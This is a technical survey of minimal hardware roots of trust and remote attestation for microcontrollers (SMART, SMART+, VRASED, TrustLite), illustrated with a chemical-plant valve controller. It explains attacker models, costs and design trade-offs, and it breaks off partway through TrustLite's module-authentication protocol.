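# Minimal hardware roots of trust for microcontrollers and embedded controllers

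## Attestation and the limits of cheap controllers

A microcontroller is a single cheap chip that holds a processor, program memory, working memory and the circuits for input and output. Manufacturers put them in electricity meters, syringe pumps, cars, motors and valves, where most run one program for years. Many are now connected to networks, and an attacker who reaches one may be able to replace its program. The Stuxnet worm did this to industrial controllers and damaged the machinery they ran.

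In remote attestation, a device called the prover gives evidence of the software it holds or runs to a distant party called the verifier, which requests and judges that evidence. Because the evidence comes from the device under suspicion, some part of that device has to be assumed sound. This part is the root of trust, the hardware and code whose correctness nobody can check from the device's own reports. In *RFC 9334*, the internet engineering community's reference text on attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues use the term for components that a manufacturer must vouch for because the device produces no evidence about them. Servers have room for a large root of trust, but a chip that costs a dollar or two offers designers very little to build one from.

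### What a low-end chip has and lacks

*SMART* (El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, 2012) used two chip families to represent low-end microcontrollers, Atmel's AVR and Texas Instruments' MSP430. Both use 16-bit memory addresses, and common models had 2 to 16 KB of working memory and 16 to 64 KB of flash memory for the program. Low-end chips have changed little since. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Caulfield, Kamran and Asokan, 2025) describes 8- and 16-bit processors that run at 1 to 16 MHz with 8 to 256 KB of memory. The more powerful Arm Cortex-M family runs at 48 to 600 MHz with up to 2 MB of flash, according to *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025).

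Cheap microcontrollers' lack of hardware protection matters more than their low speed. A laptop has a memory management unit, which gives each program its own private view of memory, and a privileged processor mode, which keeps ordinary programs away from the operating system. The cheapest microcontrollers usually have neither, so any instruction can access any address. Some have a small memory protection unit, but it may cover only three regions, all in program memory. An operating system does not fix this. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) notes that the standard version of FreeRTOS, the most common commercial real-time system for such chips, runs all its tasks at the same privilege level. An attacker who takes over the network task can therefore also read the security task's secrets.

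A controller that opens and closes a valve in a chemical plant might have a 16-bit processor running at 8 MHz and 32 KB of program memory. Part of that memory holds a checker, a small program that somebody has proved correct or approved. The checker lets a command through to the valve only if it meets a stated rule, such as keeping the valve shut while the pressure downstream is above a limit. Some proposals would put checkers like this in actuators generally. The plant's safety office wants evidence that this checker, and not an altered version of it, controls the valve.

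### One exchange of messages

The safety office's server is the verifier and the valve controller is the prover. The server sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. Attestation code on the controller then reads all 32 KB of program memory in order, combines the contents with the nonce and a secret attestation key, and sends back a short result. The server holds a copy of the approved program, so it can compute the expected result. If the two results match, the controller held the approved program when the code read its memory. If they differ, something has changed, but the server cannot tell which byte.

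Each ingredient is there because a simpler scheme fails. Without the key and the nonce, the controller would simply return a measurement of its program. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from any amount of data, such that nobody can in practice find two inputs that give the same value. An attacker could compute the hash of the approved program, store those 32 bytes inside a malicious program, and install it. The infected controller would then answer every request with the hash of the approved program, exactly as a healthy device would.

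A nonce alone does not help much. It rules out a stored answer, because the hash must now cover an unpredictable number, but malware can still hash the nonce together with a clean copy of the approved program. That copy can sit in spare memory, or on another machine that computes the hash and sends it back. El Defrawy and colleagues point out that without a secret key, anyone, including malware on the prover, can compute the hash of any input.

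So the controller needs a secret, which is usually used in one of two ways. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce the tag for a new message. The party checking the tag holds the same key and recomputes the tag. With a digital signature, only the holder of the secret key can sign, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

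With a MAC, the controller's answer is

T = MAC(K, n ‖ M)

where K is the attestation key, n the nonce, M the contents of program memory, and ‖ means that one string follows the other. *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* contains an argument that a MAC gives the verifier no less security than a signature, and that signatures gain something only when outsiders must be able to check the evidence. For the valve this could be decisive. A safety office that shares K with the controller can forge the controller's answers, so an inspector who does not trust the office learns nothing from them. The signature costs more time and code. The elliptic-curve arithmetic behind most modern signatures is slow on these chips: a single key exchange of that kind takes about 9 million cycles on an MSP430, more than a second at 8 MHz.

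The nonce also has to be long. An attacker who can send requests to the controller can collect genuine answers in advance, while the device is still clean. A 16-bit nonce has only 65,536 possible values, so at a few seconds per answer the attacker could record them all within days.

*A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* defines this exactly with three algorithms. Setup produces a key k. Attest(k, s) produces a token α for a device state s, which includes the verifier's nonce and the contents of the device. Verify(k, s, α) returns 1 exactly when Attest(k, s) = α. The definition lets a compromised prover request valid tokens for any number of states, except the one the verifier has just asked about. The protocol is secure if such a prover has only a negligible chance of producing the right token for that state. In the valve example, malware may repeatedly run the genuine attestation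 code on infected memory and study the results, but it should still be unable to produce the answer for clean memory and the current nonce.

Attestation fails if malware can read K, because the malware could then compute the correct response to any nonce. On a chip where every instruction can reach every address, any running code can read a key in ordinary memory. The same paper concludes that low-end devices cannot restrict the key to the attestation code without some hardware support.

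Researchers have also tried to do attestation without a secret. In software-based attestation, the verifier times the device's answer, using a checksum tuned so that any program faking it would run measurably slower. This requires the verifier to talk to the device directly, without network delays, and assumes that no faster machine is computing the answer for the device. El Defrawy and colleagues judged these assumptions unrealistic for many applications, which would include a valve controller at the far end of a plant network.

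### Three attackers

Whether the valve's evidence can be trusted depends on who is trying to fake it. The weakest attacker is on the network between the controller and the server, and can read, change, delay and replay messages but has not compromised the device. The key and the nonce protect against forgery and replay. Wasted time is harder to prevent, because every request makes the controller process its whole memory, and a stream of fake requests could keep it from its real work. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) note in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* that the request may therefore carry proof that it came from the verifier.

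The next attacker controls the device's software, and is the one that designers of attestation for small chips mostly have in mind. They assume this attacker can rewrite any writable memory, read anything the hardware does not explicitly protect, and trigger interrupts at will. The attacker may also know when checks are scheduled. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) gives the example of malware that erases itself just before an expected check so that the device looks healthy. The slides with which El Defrawy and colleagues presented their design start from the assumption that malicious software will lie about the state of the prover.

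The third attacker has physical access to the chip and can overwrite the program through a debugging port, infer the key from the chip's power consumption, read memory with probes, or disturb the supply voltage until the processor skips an instruction. The literature names these attackers inconsistently. *HYDRA* (2017), an attestation design for somewhat larger processors, calls the attacker who takes over the software "remote" and the one who tampers with messages "local". *PARseL* (2023) uses "physical non-intrusive" for someone who reprograms the device through its ordinary interfaces, while *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, uses the same phrase for someone who measures side effects such as power use. A claim that a design resists non-intrusive attackers is therefore hard to interpret without the paper's definition.

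Most attestation designs for small devices leave out the third attacker, who tampers with the hardware. El Defrawy and colleagues defend this by arguing that hardware attacks need direct or very close access, which they call improbable in manufacturing plants, utility stations or implanted medical devices. That is reasonable when the attacker has no access to the site. The argument is much weaker if the plant's own operator wants to get rid of the checker, perhaps because it keeps shutting a valve that earns money when open. Birkholz and colleagues similarly point out that a device may deserve more trust on one's own premises than in someone else's hands.

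### Measuring at boot and measuring while running

A device can take the measurement at either of two moments. In the first approach, code that nobody can alter runs immediately after every reset and measures the next piece of software before starting it. That piece can measure the one after it, and so on up the chain. Researchers call this a static root of trust because the chain starts from a fixed point at power-on. DICE, an industry specification for cheap devices, uses this approach. In secure boot, by contrast, the device checks a signature and refuses to start unapproved code, which protects it locally without necessarily giving a remote verifier any evidence.

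Measuring software at boot keeps malware from interfering with the measurement, because no changeable code has run yet. But the measurement can become outdated while the controller runs. If a valve controller starts in January and an attacker breaks in during March, the boot measurement in April still describes January's software.

A dynamic root of trust measures a device that is already running, and can also start the measured code in isolation from everything else on the chip. SMART was designed to do this. The measurement is fresh, but the attacker's code may be in control of the processor when the request arrives. If that code is in the second half of memory and can interrupt the measurement, it can wait until the first half has been read, copy itself there, restore the original contents of the second half, and let the measurement finish with a correct result. The usual defence is to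 disable interrupts throughout the measurement.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, whose VRASED design adds verified attestation to an MSP430, measured about 450 milliseconds to process 4 KB at 8 MHz, and the time grows in proportion to the memory. Attesting 32 KB on the valve controller would therefore take about 3.6 seconds, during which the controller does nothing else. By the same scaling, SMART's software would take about 9 seconds. With the cryptography in hardware, as in the Sancus design, attestation would take a little over one second.

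The safety office could ask for a measurement of the checker alone, which takes SMART 287 milliseconds if the checker fits in 1 KB. But this leaves 31 KB of program memory unmeasured, and if any code there can write directly to the valve's output, it can bypass the checker without changing it. Measuring all 32 KB solves that problem but does not cover working memory, where an attacker can alter return addresses to make approved code run in an unintended order.

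### Why not add a security chip?

Personal computers mostly solved the key-storage problem with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip that keeps keys away from the main processor and signs the measurements it receives. In 2012 El Defrawy and colleagues rejected TPMs for low-end devices in a footnote, because a TPM cost nearly as much as a low-end microcontroller and adding one would have roughly doubled the price of the silicon.

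TPMs are still expensive compared with the microcontrollers they would protect. Mouser's *Security ICs / Authentication ICs*, a distributor's price list from September 2026, lists Infineon's TPMs at $3.71 to $5.63 each, or about $2.11 to $3.80 in quantities of a thousand. DigiKey, another distributor, priced three MSP430 microcontrollers at $1.49 to $2.17 each in 2026. Texas Instruments' *General-purpose MCUs* lists an 80 MHz Arm chip with 64 KB of flash at about $0.97 in quantities of a thousand, so at that volume a TPM costs two to four times as much as the controller.

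The same Mouser list has cheaper security chips, small Infineon authentication chips at $0.82 to $1.79 each when bought by the thousand, so price alone may no longer rule out a second chip in an expensive valve. A second chip has another weakness, though, because a TPM, as Birkholz and colleagues explain, does not collect measurements itself and relies on another component to supply them. If that component is ordinary software on the valve controller, malware can send the TPM the hash of the approved program and receive a genuine signature on it. The controller therefore still needs something that takes the measurement accurately, either before other software runs or despite whatever else is running.

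## SMART: the smallest hardware that can attest running code

El Defrawy and colleagues designed SMART to supply that missing component on chips with no memory protection. The name stands for Secure and Minimal Architecture for (Establishing a Dynamic) Root of Trust. SMART does the slow cryptographic work in software and adds only enough hardware to protect that software and its key. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe it as the first such hardware-software design for low-end microcontrollers. El Defrawy and colleagues won a Test of Time Award for it in 2024.

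### Four additions to the chip

SMART's attestation code sits in read-only memory (ROM), which the manufacturer writes when making the chip, so nothing that runs later can change it. The code is about 500 lines of C, short enough for a person to check by hand. It computes a MAC over a region of memory and then, if the verifier requests it, starts the code stored there.

The attestation key K has its own small storage location, and the hardware lets only code running from that ROM read it. On a chip without a privileged mode, only the address of the running instruction distinguishes trusted code from other code. The processor keeps this address in a register called the program counter. Two comparators check whether the program counter lies between the ROM's lowest and highest addresses, and two more check whether the requested data address belongs to the key. If both conditions hold, the key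 reaches the data bus. If any other code tries to read the key, the chip resets.

The hardware also resets the chip if the processor enters the ROM anywhere other than its first instruction or leaves it from anywhere other than its last.

A reset that interrupts the attestation code during a calculation with K could leak the key, because data memory can keep its contents through a reset. SMART therefore adds logic that erases data memory and registers at every boot. This includes boots after a power cut, so cutting the power during a measurement does not help an attacker.

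### From the request to the jump

Suppose the valve controller's checker occupies 1 KB, from address a to address b. The safety office's server sends a nonce n, the two addresses, an address x at which to start running code, and a flag, xflag, that controls whether to start it. Ordinary software on the controller receives this message and calls the ROM code. If that software is malware, it can skip the call, but then the server gets no valid answer, which shows that something is wrong.

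Once called, the ROM code works through these steps:

1. It turns off interrupts, the signals that make a processor suspend one program and run another. It also checks that the stack pointer and the output address are valid.
2. It starts an HMAC, a standard kind of MAC built from a hash function (here SHA-1), using the key K.
3. It feeds in the request's parameters, and then every byte from a to b.
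4. It writes the result C to the output address and erases its own temporary variables.
5. If xflag is set, it jumps to x and leaves interrupts off. Otherwise it restores the earlier interrupt setting and returns.

The result is

C = HMAC(K, a ‖ b ‖ x ‖ xflag ‖ n ‖ in ‖ out ‖ Mem[a…b])

where in is an optional input for the code at x, and out is the address for the result.

C has to cover the parameters as well as the memory contents. Malware on the valve controller could keep a clean copy of the checker in spare flash and ask the ROM code to measure the copy. Because C covers a and b, the result would be wrong for the addresses the server specified. Covering x and xflag stops malware from having the genuine checker measured and then skipping the jump.

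Keeping interrupts off during the jump closes the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, the interval between measuring code and running it, in which the code can change. Otherwise, malware could set a timer to go off during the checker's first few instructions, and the code that handles the timer could rewrite the rest of the checker. With interrupts off, no other code can run until the checker gives up the processor. If C is correct and x equals a, the server can conclude that the checker ran on this controller after the request, whereas ordinary attestation shows only that the right bytes were in memory.

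C doesn't show what the checker did, though, because the ROM code computes C before the jump. El Defrawy and colleagues deal with this by calling SMART twice. To report the pressure at the valve, the device calls SMART, which measures a small reading function, stores the resulting MAC, H1, and jumps to the function. The function reads the pressure V from the sensor and calls SMART again to compute a second MAC, H2, over V and H1. The server receives V and H2 and recomputes both MACs.

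The published pseudocode leaves H1 in ordinary memory after the reading function returns. Malware could then place H1 next to a false pressure reading, call the ROM code with the same nonce, and obtain a valid H2 for the false reading. To prevent this, the reading function would have to erase every copy of H1 before giving up control of the processor.

The SMART paper also sketches an extension that would help with the 31 KB of other software on the valve controller. A piece of code would come with its own MAC and a list of the peripherals it may use, and the hardware would open those peripherals only after verifying the MAC. The paper's example is a pacemaker, where the extension could control the delivery of pacing impulses. On the valve controller, it could prevent all code except the checker from using the output that moves the valve.

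### What fails without each part

*A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* (Francillon, Nguyen, Rasmussen and Tsudik, 2014) examines whether a design like this contains anything unnecessary. They define attestation formally and identify two ways malware can cheat. It can compute the right answer without the attestation code, or it can let the genuine code run but make the answer describe the device incorrectly. They derive five properties that together should prevent both, and argue that dropping any one of them allows an attack.

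**Exclusive access to the key.** Malware that can read K can forge any answer, as the first section showed. The SMART paper regards exclusive access as the hardest property to provide on a low-end chip, and considers a custom hardware check on the program counter unavoidable.

**No leaks.** Protecting K itself is not enough if something computed from it stays in memory. HMAC works by combining the key with two fixed, public constants:

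HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here H is the hash function and ⊕ is exclusive-or. If K ⊕ ipad remains in working memory afterwards, malware can combine it with ipad again to recover K. El Defrawy and colleagues used a program-analysis tool, CQUAL, to trace every variable whose value depends on the key, so that the ROM code erases each one. A second tool, Deputy, adds checks on memory accesses, because a bug triggered by a malformed request could also expose the key.

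**Immutability.** If malware could alter the attestation code, it could make the code copy K into ordinary memory. The hardware check on the key would not stop this, because the altered code would still run from the permitted addresses. The code must therefore be immutable and run directly from ROM. If the chip first copied it into working memory, as some processors do for speed, malware could change the copy before it ran.

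**Uninterruptibility.** Malware that can interrupt the measurement can move itself into memory that the code has already read. Reading memory in random order does not prevent this, because malware can interrupt each time the code picks its next address and move only when that address is in its hiding place. An ordinary MAC calculation does not need to be uninterruptible. If malware swaps the memory contents halfway through, the server can still be sure that the genuine device computed the MAC, but it can no longer conclude that the device was clean.

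**Controlled invocation.** Malware that can start the attestation code in the middle can skip the instruction that turns off interrupts, then interrupt the rest. It can also use return-oriented programming, which strings together pieces of existing code by tampering with return addresses. A function returns to the address stored on the stack, and malware that jumps into a ROM function instead of calling it normally can choose that address. It could then make the ROM code, which is allowed to read K, skip the step that erases its traces.

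The case that all five properties are necessary is convincing, because for each property it needs only one attack that works without it. Sufficiency is harder to support, because the argument has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of. That argument is informal, and it assumes that the attestation code has no bugs, that its timing reveals nothing about the key, and that nobody tampers with the hardware. El Defrawy and colleagues also describe their security argument for SMART as informal.

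The minimality claim applies only to the five properties, not to the components that provide them. *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* translates the properties into a list of components: ROM, the two hardware checks, memory erasure, a secure reset, and instructions that turn interrupts on and off. It acknowledges that a different set of components might be equally minimal. A dedicated attestation circuit that did everything in hardware would still need the same five properties.

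SMART's rule that execution may leave the ROM only from its last instruction overlaps with uninterruptibility. An interrupt during the measurement would make the processor leave the ROM from a different instruction, which resets the chip. El Defrawy and colleagues therefore consider disabling interrupts redundant for security, and keep the step to avoid unnecessary resets.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues nevertheless report a flaw here. SMART's design relied on interrupts stopping as soon as the code turns them off, but there is a short delay, and the group found that an attacker could use it to compromise the key. This is hard to reconcile with the exit rule, which should catch an interrupt during the delay if it works as its designers describe. The question does not arise in the 2014 analysis, which requires an instruction that turns off interrupts in a single indivisible step.

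### What SMART costs

El Defrawy and colleagues added SMART to open-source versions of the AVR and MSP430 processors. They changed 151 of 3,932 lines of hardware code on the AVR and 182 of 4,593 on the MSP430, about 4% of each. One developer with no experience of that MSP430 design completed the MSP430 version in a week. The changes were almost entirely in the circuits that control memory access, so the approach might also suit processor cores that a chip maker buys and cannot modify.

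The SMART paper estimates chip area by translating both designs into logic gates for a 180-nanometre manufacturing process. It measures area in gate equivalents, each the size of a simple two-input gate. The AVR chip grew from about 103,000 to 113,000 gate equivalents and the MSP430 chip from 128,000 to 141,000, or about 10% each. At the gate size the paper gives, the added area is roughly a tenth of a square millimetre.

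Most of this is the ROM that holds the attestation code. The ROM is 4 KB for the AVR and 6 KB for the MSP430 in the paper's text, but these sizes are swapped in its table of chip areas. The text is probably right, because the MSP430's ROM has the larger area in the same table. The logic added to the MSP430 core is 700 gate equivalents in both places, but for the AVR it is 1,000 in the text and 300 in the table. Even 1,000 is only about 1% of the chip.

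The 10% overhead applies to chips with 32 KB of flash memory. The ROM doesn't shrink with the rest of the chip, so the percentage would be higher for a microcontroller with less memory. These figures are estimates from a design tool, since El Defrawy and colleagues had not yet manufactured a chip with SMART.

Time is the larger cost. Besides the 287 milliseconds for 1 KB at 8 MHz, El Defrawy and colleagues report 48 milliseconds for 32 bytes and 160 for 512 bytes. These figures imply a fixed cost of about 0.3 million processor cycles for each measurement, plus nearly 2,000 cycles per byte. For all 32 KB of program memory on the valve controller, the calculation is

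2.3 million cycles for the first KB + 31 × 1,024 × 1,995 ≈ 65.6 million cycles

or about 8.2 seconds. The earlier estimate of 9 seconds came from scaling up a figure of 9.2 million cycles for 4 KB, which De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues give for SMART. That is four times SMART's result for 1 KB, so it appears to count the fixed cost four times.

A pause that long is a serious problem for anything that runs a control loop. El Defrawy and colleagues acknowledge that SMART may be too slow for some applications and suggest computing SHA-1 in hardware instead. This would speed up the measurement without major changes to the processor, but would give up some of the hardware savings that motivated the design.

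### False requests and SMART+

Slow measurement makes fake requests more harmful. SMART does not check who sent a request, so one short message every 8 seconds could keep the valve controller measuring permanently, and the checker would never run.

The 2014 analysis assumed an honest verifier. In *Remote Attestation for Low-End Embedded Devices* (2016), Brasser, Rasmussen and colleagues consider a healthy device and an attacker who impersonates the verifier, replays its old requests or floods the device. They argue that any attestation method has to protect the device against all of these attacks.

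Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2018), in *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement*, describe the resulting extension of SMART, which they call "SMART+". The chip gains a clock that software can read but not change. When a request arrives, the ROM code first uses the clock to check that the request is recent, then checks that it came from the verifier, and only then starts measuring.

Both checks are necessary because an attacker could forge a request with the current time if requests weren't authenticated, and could record a genuine request and resend it repeatedly if there were no clock. The clock has to be read-only because malware could otherwise turn it back to make old requests look new.

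VRASED, the design by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, offers a similar check as an option but uses a counter instead of a clock. The server sends a number and an HMAC of that number under K. The controller rejects the request if the HMAC is wrong or the number is not higher than the last one it accepted. The counter has to survive a power cut, so it is stored in flash memory, and extra hardware rules stop all software except the attestation code from writing to it.

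A counter is cheaper than a clock, but it doesn't protect against an attacker on the network who intercepts a genuine request and holds it back. The request stays valid until the controller accepts a newer one, so the attacker could deliver it just as the pressure starts to rise. A clock would let the controller detect that the request was old.

In both versions, false requests still take up the controller's time, because it has to check an HMAC for each one. If the check takes 48 milliseconds, as long as SMART's shortest measurement, rejecting a false request takes the valve controller about 1/170 of the time it needs to measure its full memory. But about 20 false requests per second would still use all of the processor's time. Something other than the controller, such as a gateway that limits traffic to the valve, would have to stop an attacker who can send that many.

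Carpent and colleagues propose a different solution, which is for the controller to measure itself on a schedule. Each measurement made at time t has the form

M_t = (t, H(mem_t), MAC(K, t ‖ H(mem_t)))

where H(mem_t) is the hash of the memory at that time. The controller keeps the most recent measurements in ordinary memory and sends them when the server asks. Sending them takes almost no computation, so a false request wastes very little time and the controller does not need to authenticate it. Malware can delete or alter the stored measurements, but it cannot forge new ones without K, so the server will notice the gap.

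Scheduled measurement can also catch malware that infects the device and leaves between two visits by the server, provided that a measurement takes place while it is there. Malware that knows the schedule can still leave just before each measurement. *ERASMUS*, a shorter paper on the same design by Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, suggests choosing the intervals with a random-number generator seeded with K and hiding the timer from other software. The valve controller would still stop for 8 seconds per measurement, but the plant could schedule measurements for quiet periods, and an outsider could no longer trigger them.

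### VRASED: SMART's rules as hardware monitors

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built VRASED to replace SMART's informal security argument with a machine-checked proof, although later work found flaws that the proof had not covered. They use the same division of labour as SMART. The attestation code and the key sit in ROM, and a small hardware module enforces the rules. The code first derives a fresh key from K and the server's nonce, and then uses that to compute the MAC:

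T = HMAC(KDF(K, n), M)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret and some public data into a new secret. The result has to describe the whole measured region as it was when the code started, so the region must not change during the calculation.

The hardware module watches seven signals from the processor. These include the program counter, the address that the processor is accessing, whether it is reading or writing, and whether an interrupt has arrived. The module has a single output, a wire that resets the chip. Each rule says when that wire has to switch on. The rule that protects the key, for example, is

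¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ R_en ∧ (D_addr ∈ KR) → reset

PC is the program counter, CR is the ROM region that holds the attestation code, and KR is the region that holds the key. R_en is on when the processor is reading memory, and D_addr is the address it is reading. So if the processor reads from KR while running code outside CR, the chip resets before the next instruction.

Four monitors enforce the rules, and any one of them can reset the chip. Each is a finite-state machine, a circuit that moves between a few fixed states depending on its inputs.

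The key monitor has two states, running and reset. The monitor for entry and exit has five: outside the attestation code, at its first instruction, in the middle, at its last instruction, and reset. Execution can reach the middle only through the first instruction and leave only through the last. An interrupt while the processor is in the attestation code also causes a reset. Unlike with SMART, software that calls VRASED's attestation code therefore has to turn off interrupts first. If a programmer forgets, the key stays safe but the valve controller may restart in the middle of its work.

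The third monitor lets only the attestation code read or write a reserved part of working memory. The code does all its calculations there, so it leaves no traces of the key elsewhere. The monitor also prevents the code from writing anywhere else except the result area, so a measurement cannot damage the application's data.

The fourth monitor covers direct memory access (DMA), which lets a peripheral copy data to and from memory without the processor. Rules based on the program counter cannot detect this copying because no instruction performs it. A compromised DMA controller could read K directly, or move malware during a measurement to hide it. SMART assumes that such peripherals can be switched off while it runs. VRASED resets the chip if DMA ever touches the key or the reserved memory, or if DMA is active while the attestation code is running.

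De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that resetting the microcontroller after every violation gives malware no new way to disrupt the valve, because malware can already reset an unmodified microcontroller by causing software faults.

On an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic, VRASED needed 193 more logic cells than the unmodified MSP430 design, an increase of 6.3%. This is not comparable with SMART's 10%, which is a share of the whole chip's area and includes the ROM. VRASED also needs about 4.5 KB of ROM, almost all of it for the HMAC code. In the VRASED paper's comparison, SMART added slightly less logic, which the paper attributes to SMART's lack of protection against DMA.

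The 2,332 bytes of reserved working memory are the more significant drawback. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues present this as about 3% of the MSP430's address space, but they also say these chips have 4 to 16 KB of working memory, so the reserved part would take 57% of it on the smallest chips and 14% on the largest. On a small valve controller, that could leave too little for the application.

Three alternatives reserve no memory, but all need the chip to erase its working memory at boot, as SMART does. In the first, the attestation code erases its own traces before it finishes. In the second, the compiler adds instructions that do so. Either would take about 452 milliseconds to measure 4 KB, compared with 450 for the standard design. This figure is an estimate based on erasure code inserted by hand, because no verified compiler could add it for the MSP430. The third runs the HMAC a second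 time with a dummy key, which overwrites exactly the memory that the first run used. This doubles the time to 900 milliseconds, but it works with the existing verified code.

*CASU* (2022) uses VRASED to check that a software update is genuine before the device installs it, and *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) builds on VRASED to protect sensor data from malicious software on the sensor itself.

SMART and VRASED have to be built into the chip, so a plant cannot add them to valve controllers it already owns. They also permanently protect only one program, the attestation code in ROM. SMART can start the checker in a clean state, but its basic design does not stop other software from reading or overwriting the checker's data once the checker lets that software run again.

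## TrustLite and Sancus: many protected modules on one chip

SMART gives the valve controller's checker no private memory, so the checker would have to safely store its state, such as the pressure limit and the last position it approved, before every exit. It would also have to restore that state at every start. Saving and restoring the state this way is slow.

Two later designs give several programs on one chip private memory that lasts between calls. *Sancus* (2013), by Noorman, Agten and colleagues at KU Leuven, puts all the protection into the processor. *TrustLite* (2014), by Koeberl, Schulz and colleagues, uses simpler hardware and leaves the setup to a short trusted program that runs at every reset. Both build on SMART's idea of using the address of the running instruction to identify which program is accessing memory.

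### TrustLite's access rules

Many microcontrollers just above the cheapest have a memory protection unit, which divides memory into a fixed number of regions and sets permissions for each. It usually distinguishes only privileged code from ordinary code. The operating system therefore has to rewrite the permissions whenever it switches tasks, and an attacker who takes over the operating system through a faulty network driver can access everything.

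TrustLite uses an execution-aware memory protection unit (EA-MPU), which allows a memory access depending on which code is making it. Each rule consists of a code region C, a memory region D and a set of permissions P. An instruction at address i may perform operation o on address d only if

some rule (C, D, P) has i ∈ C, d ∈ D and o ∈ P

SMART protects its key with a single hardwired rule of this kind, whereas TrustLite's rules are programmable. They stay in force whichever program is running, so the operating system does not have to rewrite them when it switches programs.

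Suppose the valve controller has two protected modules, which Koeberl and colleagues call trustlets. One is the checker, and the other is an attestation module that holds the key K. The table below adapts the example in the TrustLite paper to this controller. In the table, r, w and x stand for permission to read, write and execute, and a dash means no access.

| Memory region | Checker | Attestation module | Operating system |
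|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's entry point | rx | rx | rx |
| Rest of the checker's code | rx | r | r |
| Checker's data and stack | rw | – | – |
| Attestation module's entry point | rx | rx | rx |
| Rest of the attestation module's code | r | rx | r |
| Attestation module's data and stack | – | rw | – |
| Attestation key K | – | r | – |
| Operating system's code | r | r | rx |
| Operating system's data and stack | – | – | rw |
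| Valve output and pressure sensor | rw | – | – |
| Timer | r | r | rw |
| EA-MPU rules | r | r | r |

If malware in the operating system tries to read K, the EA-MPU finds no rule that allows it and raises a fault. The instruction has no effect, and the processor jumps to a fault handler, passing it the address of the offending instruction. SMART would instead reset the whole chip.

The entry points prevent a different attack, in which other software jumps into the middle of a module. The checker tests the downstream pressure just before the instruction that moves the valve. Software that could jump straight to that instruction would skip the test and still run with the checker's permissions. Other programs can therefore execute only the first few bytes of a module's code, four in the TrustLite prototype. Once the processor is running those bytes, the current instruction is inside the module,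 so the module's own permissions let it execute the rest of its code.

### What happens at reset

The rules are only as good as the program that writes them. In TrustLite this is the Secure Loader, the first code to run after every reset. It works in four steps:

1. It initialises the chip and clears the old EA-MPU rules.
2. It looks for modules in program memory. For each one, it reads a description of the memory the module needs, sets up the module's stack, and enters the module's name, regions and stack pointer in a list called the Trustlet Table.
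3. It writes the rules into the EA-MPU, then makes the rules and the Trustlet Table read-only for all software, including the operating system.
4. It starts the operating system.

Step 3 takes only three register writes per region, to set its start, end and permissions. The Secure Loader then stays inactive until the next reset.

This order also avoids SMART's need to erase all memory at boot. After a reset, the checker's old data may still be in working memory, but the Secure Loader restores the rules that protect it before any untrusted code can run. The loader only has to clear memory that it is giving to a different program.

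Manufacturers can let the Secure Loader update itself, and the rules prevent any other software from changing it. But an attacker who found a bug in the Secure Loader could rewrite every rule on the chip.

### Sole control of the valve

The processor in a small microcontroller usually controls the circuits around it (its peripherals) by reading and writing special memory addresses, which is called memory-mapped input/output. Writing a number to one address might set the voltage on a motor, and reading another might return the pressure. Because the processor reaches peripherals through memory addresses, the EA-MPU can protect them the same way it protects memory. The Secure Loader gives only the checker a rule for the valve's addresses. The operating system can still receive a command from the network, but it has to call the checker to move the valve.

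Because other software can no longer bypass the checker, the safety office does not have to measure the whole program memory. It needs to know that the checker is the approved one and that the rules reserve the valve for it. Koeberl and colleagues treat remote attestation as an option and do not specify a protocol for it, but the attestation module could compute

T = MAC(K, n ‖ checker's code ‖ EA-MPU rules)

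where n is the office's nonce. At the speed of SMART's software, this would take about 0.3 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds for the whole program memory.

The shortcut depends on three conditions. The Secure Loader must be genuine, because an altered one could read K before setting any rules and then forge T. Nothing may write to the valve's addresses by direct memory access, a problem that Koeberl and colleagues leave to future work. The rules must also cover any register that selects which circuit drives the valve's output pin, because malware could otherwise connect the pin to a different peripheral and bypass the checker.

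### Interrupting a module

Unlike SMART, TrustLite allows interrupts at any time, but an ordinary interrupt would leak data. The processor normally saves only a few registers and leaves the others unchanged, so the interrupt handler, which belongs to the untrusted operating system, can read them. If the interrupt came while the attestation module was computing a MAC, those registers could contain part of K.

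Koeberl and colleagues changed the circuit that responds to interrupts, which they call the exception engine. It saves all the registers on the module's own stack, where only the module can read them. It then records the module's stack pointer in the Trustlet Table, clears the general-purpose registers, and switches to the operating system's stack before starting the handler.

To resume the module, the operating system jumps to the module's entry point. The module's first instruction has to restore its stack pointer from the Trustlet Table, because another interrupt could arrive right after that instruction. Without the correct stack pointer, the hardware would try to save the module's registers in the wrong place. The EA-MPU would normally block the write, so the module would stop without leaking anything.

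The handler also receives the address of the interrupted instruction, so malware could learn which branch the module had taken. Koeberl and colleagues suggest always reporting the module's entry point instead.

On TrustLite's processor, an ordinary interrupt takes about 21 cycles to reach the first instruction of the handler. Interrupting a module adds 21 more: 2 to detect that a module is running, 10 to save the registers, and 9 to clear them and record the stack pointer. Interrupting any other code adds only the 2 cycles for detection. At 8 MHz, the 42 cycles needed to interrupt a module take about 5 microseconds.

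### How modules check each other

The attestation module might want the checker's list of refused commands for its report to the safety office. Both modules have to be sure that malware is not impersonating the other. TrustLite handles this with one exchange of messages. If A is the attestation module and B the checker, the exchange goes as follows:

1. A looks up B in the Trustlet Table and reads the EA-MPU rules to confirm that B's memory is isolated. It can also hash B's code and compare the result with an expected value.
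2. A calls B's entry point with the message (A, B, N_A), where N_A is a new nonce.
3. B checks A in the same way, then calls A's entry point with (A, B, N_A, N_B), which adds a nonce of its own.
4. Both compute tk = hash(A, B, N_A, N_B) and use this token to authenticate later messages.

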